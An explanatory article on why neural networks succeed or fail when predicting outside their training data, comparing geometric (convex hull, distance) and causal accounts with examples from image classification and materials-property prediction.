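# How neural networks predict outside their training data: geometric and causal explanations

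## What it means to predict outside the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the function's outputs match a limited set of known examples. A network that estimates crop yields, for example, may train on records from a few hundred fields and then be used for a field, season or dose of fertiliser unlike any in the records. Networks do well on some inputs of this kind and are badly wrong on others. Researchers have proposed two broad explanations. According to the geometric explanation, a network's success depends on where the new input lies relative to the training examples. The causal explanation is that networks succeed when they have captured the data-generating process, meaning the real process that produces the inputs and their correct outputs.

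### How a network computes and learns

The simplest kind of network is the feedforward network, or multilayer perceptron, which is made of units. Each unit takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function φ (the activation function). Its output is φ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. Two activation functions are common. ReLU (rectified linear unit), φ(z) = max(0, z), turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Units with the same inputs form a layer. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the final layer usually just takes a weighted sum.

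A network of two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x. The first unit has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of −1, and both have a bias of zero. Their outputs add up to max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|. For the input 3 the units output (3, 0), and for −3 they output (0, 3). The list of numbers a layer uses to encode an input is called a representation. A person chose the weights in this example, but in a real network training determines the weights and therefore the representation, which may be hundreds of numbers long.

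Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on its examples. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and correct outputs yᵢ, a common choice is the mean squared error, L = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It computes how fast the loss would rise as each weight increases, then moves that weight a little in the opposite direction using the update w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is the learning rate. Because the trained network is a formula, it also returns outputs for inputs outside the training examples, but the loss doesn't measure the error of those outputs.

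Different rules can fit the same training examples but give different outputs for new inputs. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gave the pairs 2→2, 4→4, 6→6 and 8→8 and asked what should go with 7. Most people would answer 7, but the rule "copy even numbers, and subtract one from odd numbers" also fits the four pairs, and it gives 6. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such rule over another.

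### Three boundaries around the data

"Outside the training data" can mean at least three things, and a small field trial is enough to show the differences between them. Suppose each plot gets up to 10 units of either nitrogen or phosphate, but not both. With nitrogen on the horizontal axis and phosphate on the vertical axis, all the plots lie on the two arms of an L.

The support is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support and measures it by the average loss over a distribution of inputs there.

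The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. For the L, the hull is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), the shape a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the points. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun count a point in the hull or on its edge as interpolation, and any other point as extrapolation.

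The loosest boundary is a box that spans each feature's range in the training data, from its smallest value to its largest. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition, under which an input is outside if any feature falls outside its range. For the trial, the box is a square that runs from 0 to 10 on each axis.

A plot with 3 units of each fertiliser is outside the support, because no training plot had both, but it is inside the triangle. A plot with 8 units of each is outside the triangle but inside the square, and a plot with 12 units of nitrogen alone is outside all three. If the two fertilisers together scorch the crop, a prediction for (3, 3) could be badly off even though the point is inside both the hull and the box. Sarle (2002) warns of this sort of case in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, noting that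 large "holes" within the data may also require extrapolation.

The choice of boundary also matters for tests. Dubois and colleagues preferred the box because, they argued, a model that can extrapolate beyond it could also extrapolate under the hull definition. The plot at (8, 8) weakens this argument, since it lies outside the hull but inside the box, and a test limited to points outside the box would never include it.

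The support is a property of a distribution, while researchers usually compute the convex hull from a finite sample. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the example of training points drawn at random from the circumference of a circle. Another point drawn the same way is in the support, but with probability one it falls outside the hull of the earlier points. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in high dimensions, almost every new sample of ordinary data also falls outside the hull.

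All three boundaries also depend on the coordinates. If the training inputs x run from −π to π, then x = 7 is outside by any definition. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) replaces x with the pair (sin x, cos x), which maps 7 to the same point as 7 − 2π, or about 0.72, well inside the training range. A transformation of this kind, applied to the input before it reaches the model, is called a feature map.

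The literature also uses "interpolation" in a second sense, which causes confusion. In this sense, a model interpolates when it fits its training data with zero error. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) traces how writers on "benign overfitting" use the word this way, for models that do well on new data despite a perfect fit. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) reports that whether a perfect fit to noisy data does harm depends on the setting. The two meanings are independent, since a network that fits every training point exactly can still be given an input far outside the hull, and a straight line that misses every training point can still make a prediction for an input in the middle of them. From here on, "interpolation" refers to where an input lies relative to the training data, unless the text says otherwise.

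### Failures in the 1990s

Researchers noticed early that neural networks had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. M. A. Kramer and J. A. Leonard reported in 1990 and 1991 that multilayer perceptrons behaved anomalously in a diagnosis application. Barnard and Wessels (1992), in *Extrapolation and interpolation in neural network classifiers*, replied that the problem was a poor match between task and technique. Some applications need only interpolation, while others also need extrapolation, and in their simulations perceptrons performed satisfactorily on suitable applications. Xu and colleagues cite that article, along with one by Haley and Soloway from the same year, as early evidence that feedforward networks fail to extrapolate simple polynomials, though Barnard and Wessels were writing about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In 1993, someone asked on a newsgroup whether a network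 trained on cos x between −π and π would continue the curve beyond that range. Armstrong (1993) answered that it almost certainly would not, and that the best one could hope for was a flat line at −1, the value of the cosine at both ends of the range.

In an experiment that people still argue about, Marcus trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. The network had ten input units, ten output units and ten hidden units between them. It learned the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers. Marcus then trained it on only the even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and tested it on odd ones. Given ten ones, it returned nine ones and a zero. In decimal, it turned 1,023 into 1,022, which is the "subtract one from odd numbers" rule from the earlier puzzle. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples did not help.

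This happens because gradient descent changes each weight by the product of the learning rate, an error signal, and the activity of the unit that feeds the weight. If the last input is 0 in every training example, the weights leading out of it never change from their random starting values. The last output unit has a target of 0 every time, so it learns to output 0. Training adjusts the weights into each output unit without using the other units' targets, so learning to copy the first nine digits does not help the network copy the tenth. Marcus also trained the network to copy all ten digits first, and then to reverse strings using only even numbers. The reversal did not generalize to odd numbers either.

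In Marcus's terms, the odd numbers lay outside the "training space", the set of inputs whose feature values all occur in training. For binary inputs, this is the box around the training examples, not their convex hull. Marcus gives the example of 111, which is in the training space of 101 and 011 even though no weighted average of the two produces it. Marcus said the network's answer was a reasonable induction, consistent with the examples, and that the only problem was that people answer differently.

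The result covers networks that train each connection separately, as just described. Browne (2002) returned to the copying task in *Representation and Extrapolation in Multilayer Perceptrons* and found that the choice of input representation markedly affected extrapolation. Later researchers also built a network that handles items it never trained on, a counterexample that Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Exactness at Inference*.

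### What universal approximation covers

The universal approximation theorem guarantees a close approximation only on a bounded region of inputs. People often cite it in response to such failures, arguing that a big enough network should be able to learn anything. Under the theorem, for any continuous function f, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network g satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, states the result using a sequence of networks whose worst error on each such K shrinks to zero.

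Inside K, a ReLU network with one input can approximate a smooth curve with connected straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues show that if a piece joins two points on the curve, its error is at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative, where h is the width of the piece. For x² this is h²/4, so halving the width cuts the error to a quarter. More data also helps. In a network fixed at twelve units, increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error on x² from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because training could put the bends in better places.

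None of this constrains g outside K. If two functions agree on K but differ by more than 2ε at some point outside it, a network that is within ε of both on K cannot be within ε of both at that point. Enlarging K only moves the problem outwards. Van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, notes that the usual theorems allow errors that grow exponentially with the size of the input, and asks which functions a network can approximate on the whole of space at once. Networks can approximate continuous functions that tend to zero at infinity, but not sin x or eˣ unless the activation function is tailored to them. A ReLU or tanh network with one input cannot approximate sin x everywhere because it approaches a straight line far from the origin. A sloping line eventually leaves the range between −1 and 1, and a flat line misses either the peaks or the troughs by at least 1.

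Marcus pointed out another gap in the theorem. It concerns what some network can represent and doesn't guarantee that training will find that network. But the theorem doesn't prove that networks fail outside the training data either, because it doesn't cover that region. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) therefore goes further than the mathematics when it concludes that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data". Xu and colleagues start from the observation that gradient descent restricts which functions a network learns, and that this affects its predictions both within the training data's range and outside it.

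### Causes in the world and causes in the network

Position is not the only thing that can go wrong. Suppose the field trial records the nitrogen dose, the yield, and the number of trailer loads that leave each plot at harvest. The causal graph is short:

dose → yield → trailer loads

In the causal graph, an arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. A mechanism is the part of the process that determines a variable from its direct causes. Here one mechanism determines the yield from the dose, along with soil and weather, which the graph leaves out. Another determines the number of trailer loads from the yield. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its usual causes. Doubling the dose changes the yield and, through it, the number of loads. Sending extra trailers to the field changes the number of loads but not the yield. A mechanism is invariant when it stays the same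 from one setting to another. The wheat's response to nitrogen may well be the same on the next farm, but the same yield may make a different number of loads there because the trailers may be a different size.

Suppose a network is trained to predict yield from nitrogen dose and the number of trailer loads, on a farm where every trailer carries one tonne. The number of loads matches the yield in tonnes, so the network can bring its loss close to zero by copying the number of loads and ignoring the dose. On the next farm, the trailers carry two tonnes. A plot there gets 10 units of nitrogen, yields 8 tonnes and sends out 4 loads, so a network that copies the loads predicts 4 tonnes. If the first farm had plots on poor soil that got 10 units and yielded 4 tonnes, this input is inside the support, the hull and the box. The new data are still out-of-distribution (OOD), which means that they come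 from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not they leave its support.

With records from several farms, one could look for a relation that holds on every farm. Aguilar and colleagues describe this as a way to choose between models that fit equally well, and note that this comparison isn't possible with a single stretch of training data.

Causal language can also describe what happens inside a network, which is easy to confuse with causation in the world. In an activation intervention, researchers overwrite a value inside a network and observe how the output changes. In the trailer network, overwriting the units that carry the number of loads would change the predicted yield, even though the number of loads has no effect on how much wheat grows. The experiment shows how the network computes its answer, but not whether that computation matches the world.

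### The three accounts

On the geometric account, how well a network predicts for a new input depends on where that input lies relative to the training data. Some measure of position, such as whether the input is inside the hull or how close it is to a training example, should therefore separate good predictions from bad ones before anyone knows the right answers. Sarle's advice to gather enough data to avoid extrapolation rests on this view, and Balestriero and colleagues quote that advice as a common adage to dispute it.

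The representational account is also geometric, but it uses an input's position in a learned or chosen representation rather than in raw coordinates. An input that is far from the training data in raw coordinates may be close to it in that representation. If this account is right, changing only the representation, with the same training examples, can make a network succeed on inputs where it had failed.

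On the causal account, predicting well outside the training data depends on capturing mechanisms that stay the same when the distribution changes. A network that has relied on something like the trailers should therefore make errors even on familiar-looking inputs, while a network that has captured a mechanism should predict well on inputs far from the training data if the mechanism still holds there.

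The geometric and causal accounts overlap. Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data, which is a claim about both representations and mechanisms. Xu and colleagues offer a geometric reading of a standard causal example. If camels appear only in deserts in the training photographs, a network may come to rely on the sand. On the causal reading, this is an error because sand does not make an animal a camel. Xu and colleagues point out that the training data also lack certain combinations of features, such as camels on grass, so their condition for correct extrapolation fails. Both readings predict the same mistake, so observing it cannot decide between them.

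## Test sets and the convex hull: digits, photographs and crystals

Researchers usually test an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, on pictures they held back from training. These come from the same distribution as the training pictures, so they are inside its support. Balestriero and colleagues dispute the common assumption that the test pictures are also inside the convex hull of the training set, and that the network does well on them by filling in between training examples. If they are right that new samples in more than about 100 dimensions almost never fall inside the hull, then networks that classify new pictures well are almost always extrapolating, and hull membership cannot distinguish good predictions from bad ones.

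### Why new pictures fall outside the hull

A point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in some direction. With one feature there are only two directions, up and down, and a new value is larger or smaller than all N earlier ones with probability 2/(N + 1), or 0.004% for 50,000 training examples. With more features there are far more directions, because the new point might be the most extreme in any weighted sum of the features. Being inside the box around the data is much easier, since each feature only has to fall within its own training range. If each example is a list of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, a new example has about an 88% chance of falling inside the box around 50,000 others and practically no chance of falling inside their hull.

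Real pictures are less random than this. If someone photographs a cup on a turntable, each photograph may contain thousands of pixel values, but the angle of the turntable alone accounts for all the differences between them. The number of variables needed to describe the data is its intrinsic dimension. Balestriero and colleagues found that whether new pictures fall inside the hull depends on d* rather than on the intrinsic dimension. They define d* as the dimension of the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the data. If a circle is drawn on a poster in a room, each point on it has three coordinates, but the circle's intrinsic dimension is one and its d* is two, because the smallest flat space that contains it is the plane of the poster.

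They separated the three quantities with synthetic data, using 500,000 random trials to estimate the probability that a new point fell inside the hull. When the points came from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution that filled the whole space, the training set had to grow exponentially with the dimension to keep that probability constant. The same happened when the points came from a one-dimensional curve that wound through all the dimensions, so a low intrinsic dimension did not help. When the points stayed in a flat four-dimensional space, adding dimensions around it did not change the training set size needed.

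The experiments on real pictures used three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 numbers each) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 150,528 numbers each). The researchers reduced each picture to fewer pixels, either by keeping only a central patch or by blurring and shrinking the whole picture, and then repeated the test with more pixels. In every case the share of test pictures inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixels rose, and was negligible long before the pictures reached full size.

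They then repeated the test on a network's representations of the pictures. ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, encodes each picture as 512 numbers. The table gives the percentage of test pictures inside the hull when the test used only 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers, chosen at random. The pretrained network had learned from ImageNet, while the untrained one still had its random starting weights.

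| Pictures | Network | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pretrained | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| MNIST | untrained | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | untrained | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| ImageNet | pretrained | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet | untrained | 91% | 30% | 3% |

The percentages at 30 coordinates are upper limits for the full representation. A weighted average of the training points is still one, with the same weights, after some coordinates are dropped, so a picture outside the hull on 30 coordinates is also outside it on all 512. Training ResNet18 to recognise photographs had little effect on how many new ones fell inside the hull. Training made more difference on MNIST.

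### How many points a hull needs

Balestriero and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem that they misstate. They credit Bárány and Füredi (1988) with showing that, for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. Bárány and Füredi's threshold is close to 2^(d/2), but it concerns whether any of the N points lies inside the hull of the others.

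As a sample grows, it will contain some point inside the convex hull of the rest long before a new point is likely to fall inside the hull. The birthday problem shows a similar difference. Among 23 people, there is about an even chance that some pair shares a birthday, but only a 6% chance that a newcomer shares a birthday with one of them.

The probability that one new point, drawn uniformly from the ball, falls inside the hull equals the average share of the ball's volume that the hull covers. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that this share goes from 0 to 1 when N is around d^((d+1)/2). In 30 dimensions the misquoted formula gives about 1,100 points and the correct one about 8 × 10²². Both formulas describe limits for large d, so these figures only indicate the scale. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the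 smaller number, since 50,000 training pictures left almost every CIFAR-10 test picture outside the hull at 30 dimensions.

The correction makes the original conclusion stronger for a ball. The amount of data needed for the hull to contain most new points also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) contrasts the ball with the cube, for which exponentially many points are enough. For Gaussian points, which Balestriero and colleagues think resemble the network's representations, Bonnet and colleagues put the threshold near e^(d/2), or about 150 points in 10 dimensions, 22,000 in 20 and 3.3 million in 30. With training sets of 50,000 pictures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a million for ImageNet, most test pictures should be inside the hull at 10 dimensions and outside it at 30, as they were. The threshold predicts the results less well in between,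 where only 26% of test pictures were inside the hull of a million ImageNet pictures. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions the Gaussian threshold has more than 660 digits, so collecting more photographs will not help.

The main claim therefore holds despite the error in the theorem. Nearly all test pictures are outside the hull and networks classify most of them correctly, so being outside the hull does not mean that a prediction will fail. This rules out the simplest form of the geometric account, but position may still matter. Because almost every picture is outside the hull, knowing that a picture is outside does not help predict whether the network will get it wrong, but a finer measure of position might.

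### How far outside, and what happens there

The distance from a test picture to the hull gives more detail than whether the picture is inside or outside. A few months before Balestriero and colleagues, Yousefzadeh (2021) reported in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that every test picture in MNIST and CIFAR-10 is outside the hull, and also calculated how far. The calculation finds the blend of training pictures xᵢ closest to a test picture x, by choosing non-negative weights αᵢ that sum to one and minimise ‖x − Σ αᵢxᵢ‖. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the closest blend used only 26 of the 50,000 training pictures.

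The farthest CIFAR-10 test picture was about 3,500 units from the hull, which is 13,621 units across at its widest. Even that picture was closer to the hull than two training pictures are to each other on average (4,838 units). When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values at random, the distances grew by orders of magnitude. The difference between a test picture and its closest blend tended to involve the object in the picture, so the real distances were not just noise. Yousefzadeh concludes that classifying these pictures takes a moderate amount of extrapolation.

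On this view, the key factor is how a network's decision boundaries, the surfaces where it switches from one category to another, extend outside the hull. Training data determine the boundaries fairly well among the training points, but many different extensions fit the same data. Yousefzadeh illustrates this with two groups of points on a plane, separated perfectly by a polynomial curve of degree seven. Changing the curve outside the points while keeping its shape among them requires higher-degree terms, and with those terms infinitely many curves fit the data. Small ReLU networks showed the same freedom. Three networks with 30 units, just enough to separate the groups, were each trained differently. All three classified every training point correctly but had different boundaries outside the hull. Yousefzadeh suggests that this is why networks need more parameters than it takes to fit their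 data, and why the details of training matter so much.

The demonstration shows that training can affect what happens outside the hull, but it does not show which continuation a network picks for photographs or why that continuation is usually a good one. It was also done in two dimensions, and the three networks drew slightly different boundaries inside the hull too. The hull's edge may have no special importance. The data do not fully determine a network's predictions anywhere between or around the training points, and a photograph just past the edge may be no harder to classify than one just inside it.

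An image's position can help identify it even when it lies outside the hull. Yousefzadeh cites earlier work with Huang in which they compared each MNIST test image with ten hulls, one for each digit, using 100 features computed from the pixels. Picking the nearest hull gave the correct digit more than 98.5% of the time.

### Between neighbours on a curve

A point can be outside the hull and still have training examples on either side of it. For example, suppose the training points are at 0 and 10 degrees on a circle of radius 1. A new point at 5 degrees is halfway between them along the curve. Their convex hull is the chord that joins them, and the middle of the chord is cos 5°, or about 0.9962, from the centre, so the new point is outside the hull by about 0.004. For training points a small angle θ apart, measured in radians, the gap is close to θ²/8. Placing them 5 degrees apart instead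 of 10 reduces it to about 0.001, but no finite number of training points eliminates it. The new point would be inside the hull if each point were described by its angle alone, because 5 is between 0 and 10.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) argues that the same thing happens inside networks. If two units respond to a single quantity, each with a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a different value, their pair of outputs traces a bent path as the quantity changes. Inputs between two training inputs are then represented off the straight line between the training inputs' representations. A hull test on the units' raw outputs, such as the one on ResNet18, would count all of them as extrapolation, even though they lie between the training inputs in the only quantity that varies.

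Bonnasse-Gahot looked for the underlying quantities with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. The original networks classified MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, and each had a layer of 128 units just before its output. The autoencoder learned to compress that layer's 128 values into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then rebuild them. Bonnasse-Gahot fed the rebuilt values back into the original network, whose weights stayed fixed, and checked whether it still classified test pictures as well as before. The width of the narrowest middle layer that preserved the accuracy was the estimate of the intrinsic dimension. On artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, the method recovered the correct value.

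Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to represent each real picture. In those compressed coordinates, almost all the test pictures were inside the hull of the training pictures. More accurate networks also had lower intrinsic dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot concluded that, in the right space, the networks were interpolating after all.

The hull result is weak evidence about learning, because with tens of thousands of training points in so few dimensions, nearly everything is inside the hull whatever the network has learned. Even ResNet18 with random weights had around 90% of test pictures inside the hull on ten of its 512 numbers. The accuracy check is also lenient, since a compression that kept only a picture's category would pass. The compression is better evidence about learning, since 128 numbers could shrink to eight or fewer without loss of accuracy, and this worked best for the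 best networks. This result undercuts Yousefzadeh's claim that there was no trace of a low-dimensional space in which test pictures fall inside the hull. That claim rested on a hull test of 64 raw outputs in a trained network, which cannot detect a curved space.

### Hull membership against distance

The experiments with 16 compressed numbers are more useful, because about half the test pictures were inside the hull and half outside. Bonnasse-Gahot could therefore compare the two groups, and also test hull membership against a simpler measure, the distance from a test picture to its nearest training picture. Pictures closer to the training set were more likely to be classified correctly, whether distance was measured in the compressed coordinates or the original 128. A statistical model that used both measures to predict whether the network would be right relied mainly on distance. Being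 inside the hull helped in some experiments, but not reliably across networks and datasets. The main exception was a group of networks without convolutional layers (layers designed for images) trained on CIFAR-10. These networks were poor classifiers, and some measures of distance did not follow the pattern for them.

Distance from the training data can be a better guide than the hull. Suppose, for example, that a seed company runs germination trials in two rooms, one kept between 0 and 5 °C and the other between 40 and 45 °C, and no seeds germinate in either. A network trained on these records can fit them perfectly by predicting zero germination at every temperature. At 20 °C, which is near the middle of the hull but 15 degrees from the nearest training temperature, most of the seeds would germinate, so the network is badly wrong. At 46 °C, which is outside the hull but only 1 degree from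 the nearest training temperature, its prediction of zero is right.

The distance to a training input also gives a mathematical bound on the network's error. Suppose the true function f changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the network g by at most M. If the network's error at a training input is e, then its error at a new input a distance r away is at most e + (K + M)r, because f changes by at most Kr over that distance and g by at most Mr. Being inside the hull gives no such guarantee, because the hull can contain large gaps like the one between the two rooms.

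The bound is useful only when K and M are small, which depends on the coordinates. Yousefzadeh notes that in raw pixels, moving a cat across a photograph can cover a large distance without changing the correct answer. The bound also assumes that the true function stays the same, but for the farm network it changed when the trailers changed size.

### Crystals with an element left out

Test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Materials science is a harder test because researchers want predictions for compounds unlike any they already know. A common task is to predict a crystal's formation energy, which is the compound's energy relative to that of its separate elements. It is measured in electronvolts (eV) per atom, and lower values mean a more stable compound.

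Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built more than 700 tests by removing whole groups of crystals from three databases of between 76,000 and about a million entries each. In some tests they left out one element, for example by training a model on every crystal without magnesium and then testing it on the crystals with magnesium. In others they left out a whole row or column of the periodic table, or all the crystals with a certain type of symmetry. When an element is missing from training, every compound that contains it is outside the support. If the model's inputs are the amounts of each element, those compounds are also outside the hull and the box.

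The models did surprisingly well. Li and colleagues scored them with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test set's average. ALIGNN, a graph neural network that treats a crystal as a web of linked atoms, scored above 0.95 for 85% of the left-out elements in the Materials Project, a large public database. XGBoost, a much simpler method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, scored above 0.95 for 68%. With a random split of the same database, ALIGNN had scored 0.996. Crystals with left-out symmetry types were even easier to predict, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for every space group, the finest symmetry category in the study.

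Li and colleagues attribute much of this to how the models represent elements. ALIGNN and XGBoost receive properties such as an element's electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table, so an element missing from training still has neighbours on either side. A model that gives each element its own separate input lacks this information, and Marcus's copying network failed on the last digit for the same reason. LLM-Prop, a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals and treats each element's name as a separate word, was the worst of the five models on most of the left-out elements, despite doing well on random splits. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison alone cannot prove that representation is the cause. A good representation can also work with little data. In a smaller experiment with about 1,200 structures made from the six elements from chromium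 to copper, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever element was missing, close to its 0.93 on a random split.

Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the clear failures. For hydrogen and fluorine R² was negative, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average. ALIGNN consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen and oxygen compounds but still ranked them fairly well, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 between predicted and true values.

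To see whether position could explain the difference, the researchers flattened each model's representation of the crystals to two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They counted a test crystal as covered if the training crystals were dense enough around it. "Outside" here therefore means in a sparsely populated region of the flattened representation, not outside the convex hull. When magnesium was left out, 76% of the magnesium compounds were covered. When oxygen was left out, 87% of the oxygen compounds were not covered, and R² was near zero for those and above 0.9 for the rest. Only 13% of hydrogen compounds were covered, with an R² of 0.8.

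Li and colleagues conclude that most of the 700 tests were of the easy, covered kind, but they illustrate this with individual cases rather than a count of all 700. The journal version, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2025), published under the same title in *Communications Materials*, keeps this conclusion but describes good performance on "many" tests where the preprint had "most". The flattening could also overstate coverage by making points look more surrounded than they are. Balestriero and colleagues had applied eight similar methods, though not UMAP, to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner is outside the hull of all the others, but the two-dimensional pictures placed many of them in the middle of the others. Even so, prediction errors were larger on average for the crystals that UMAP marked as uncovered, as they should be if UMAP is a useful measure of position.

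The distinction also changes how to read the well-known claim by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, that their large graph networks showed "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities at scale", including on crystals with more than four different elements. Li and colleagues trained on crystals with up to four elements and found that the training data covered 92% of those with five or more. Errors on these crystals were lower than on a random test set, and they fell steadily as the training set grew, without the sudden jump that would justify the word "emergent". Boosted trees had managed the same task in earlier work.

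### When more data makes predictions worse

For the uncovered elements, more training data helped little and sometimes increased the error. On the Materials Project, increasing the training set from 100 to 100,000 crystals worsened ALIGNN's already poor predictions for fluorine compounds. On the largest database, ALIGNN's average error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million crystals. Longer training had a similar effect. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then kept rising.

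The hydrogen result is hard to explain by distance alone. In fixed coordinates, adding training examples cannot shrink the hull or increase the distance to the nearest example. Hydrogen compounds were therefore no further from the data with a million training crystals than with 10,000, yet the predictions for them got much worse. The function that the network learned had changed. With 1% of the data, its errors on hydrogen compounds were centred near zero, and with more data they shifted towards overestimates. Li and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the chemistry of the other elements, but say that the root cause is still unknown.

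To find out which inputs were involved, Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, then measured how much each feature contributed to its corrections. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, most of the correction came from features that describe a compound's chemical composition, and much less from those that describe the arrangement of its atoms. They infer that the relation between composition and energy is different for these elements. If so, the failure fits both the representational and the causal accounts, because hydrogen compounds are in a sparse region of the representation and the rule that the network learned from other compounds does not hold for them.

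### Energies beyond the training range

The most useful new materials often have extreme properties, so a model may need to predict values beyond those in its training data. A crystal may be made of familiar elements in a familiar arrangement and still have a formation energy higher or lower than any the model was trained on. In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026), Sugiura and Mizoguchi of the University of Tokyo tested a way to predict such values. For most of their results, "outside" therefore means outside the range of the training outputs, rather than outside any of the three boundaries around the inputs.

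Researchers usually train a graph network end to end, adjusting the layers that build the representation together with the layer that predicts the energy. Sugiura and Mizoguchi instead took three graph networks that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of molecules on catalyst surfaces, froze their weights, and joined their representations into one list of numbers. They then fitted a simple regression model to predict the energy from that list. For comparison, they trained one of the three networks, CGCNN, end to end on the same examples.

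Their first dataset contained 9,024 layered crystals, each made of a host structure with another element inserted between its layers, so they could hold out new hosts, extreme energies, or both. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in eV per atom.

| Test crystals | Frozen networks with simple regression | CGCNN trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.055 | 0.063 |
| New hosts | 0.099 | 0.120 |
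| Energies outside the training range | 0.205 | 0.378 |
| New hosts and extreme energies | 0.199 | 0.308 |

The gap is small for new hosts and large for new energies, where CGCNN's predictions clustered near the range it had trained on. This was clearer in the second dataset, where the models trained on alloys that were in the Materials Project in 2018, with energies up to 1.575 eV per atom, and then predicted those added by 2021, which went up to 4.416. Above the old maximum, the error was 0.881 with frozen networks, 68% lower than the 2.778 with CGCNN. It was still almost six times the frozen networks' error of 0.151 within the old range.

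Sugiura and Mizoguchi explain the difference by saying that end-to-end training ties the representation to the range of energies in the training data, while a simple regression continues the trend. However, the two methods differ in several ways, since one uses three networks and the other uses one. A comparison that changes only the representation is more informative. With the same type of regression, the error above the old maximum was 2.262 with hand-designed features and 0.881 with the networks' representations. The representational account predicts this drop, but the frozen networks had also learned from millions of other structures.

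The journal *PRX Intelligence* published the work in November 2026. *Teaching AI to Venture into Uncharted Chemical Territory* (Wanjek, 2026) quotes Mizoguchi as saying that "more complexity is not the answer" to extrapolation in materials. But the method had trouble with two kinds of host, one of which was a compound of yttrium and oxygen. The frozen networks' original training data included yttrium, but very few of the layered crystals contained it, so the regression had few examples to fit. Predictions were good for lithium, which was absent from the networks' original training data but common among the layered crystals.

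The other was graphite. Carbon was plentiful in both sets of data, but graphite was the only electrically neutral host, and its electrons spread out across whole layers, as they do in few other crystals in the data. Sugiura and Mizoguchi describe both cases as "discontinuous" extrapolation, meaning a jump into a different chemical regime rather than the continuation of a trend. They drew this distinction after seeing which predictions had failed, so using it to decide which predictions to trust would require a measure that can be applied in advance. They also report that adding well-chosen training examples substantially improves predictions for rare electronic structures like graphite's.

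## What a network outputs far from its data: curves and distorted images

For simple networks, we can work out mathematically what form the output takes far from the training data. A ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line, and a tanh network's output levels off. Image classifiers' outputs often move towards a constant as pictures become more distorted, although in other experiments their confidence has increased far from the training data.

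### Straight pieces

The graph of a ReLU unit with one input x, weight w and bias b has a single bend, at x = −b/w. It is flat on one side of the bend and slopes on the other. Adding up such units gives a graph made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per unit. Past the last bend in either direction, no unit switches on or off, so the graph continues in a straight line indefinitely.

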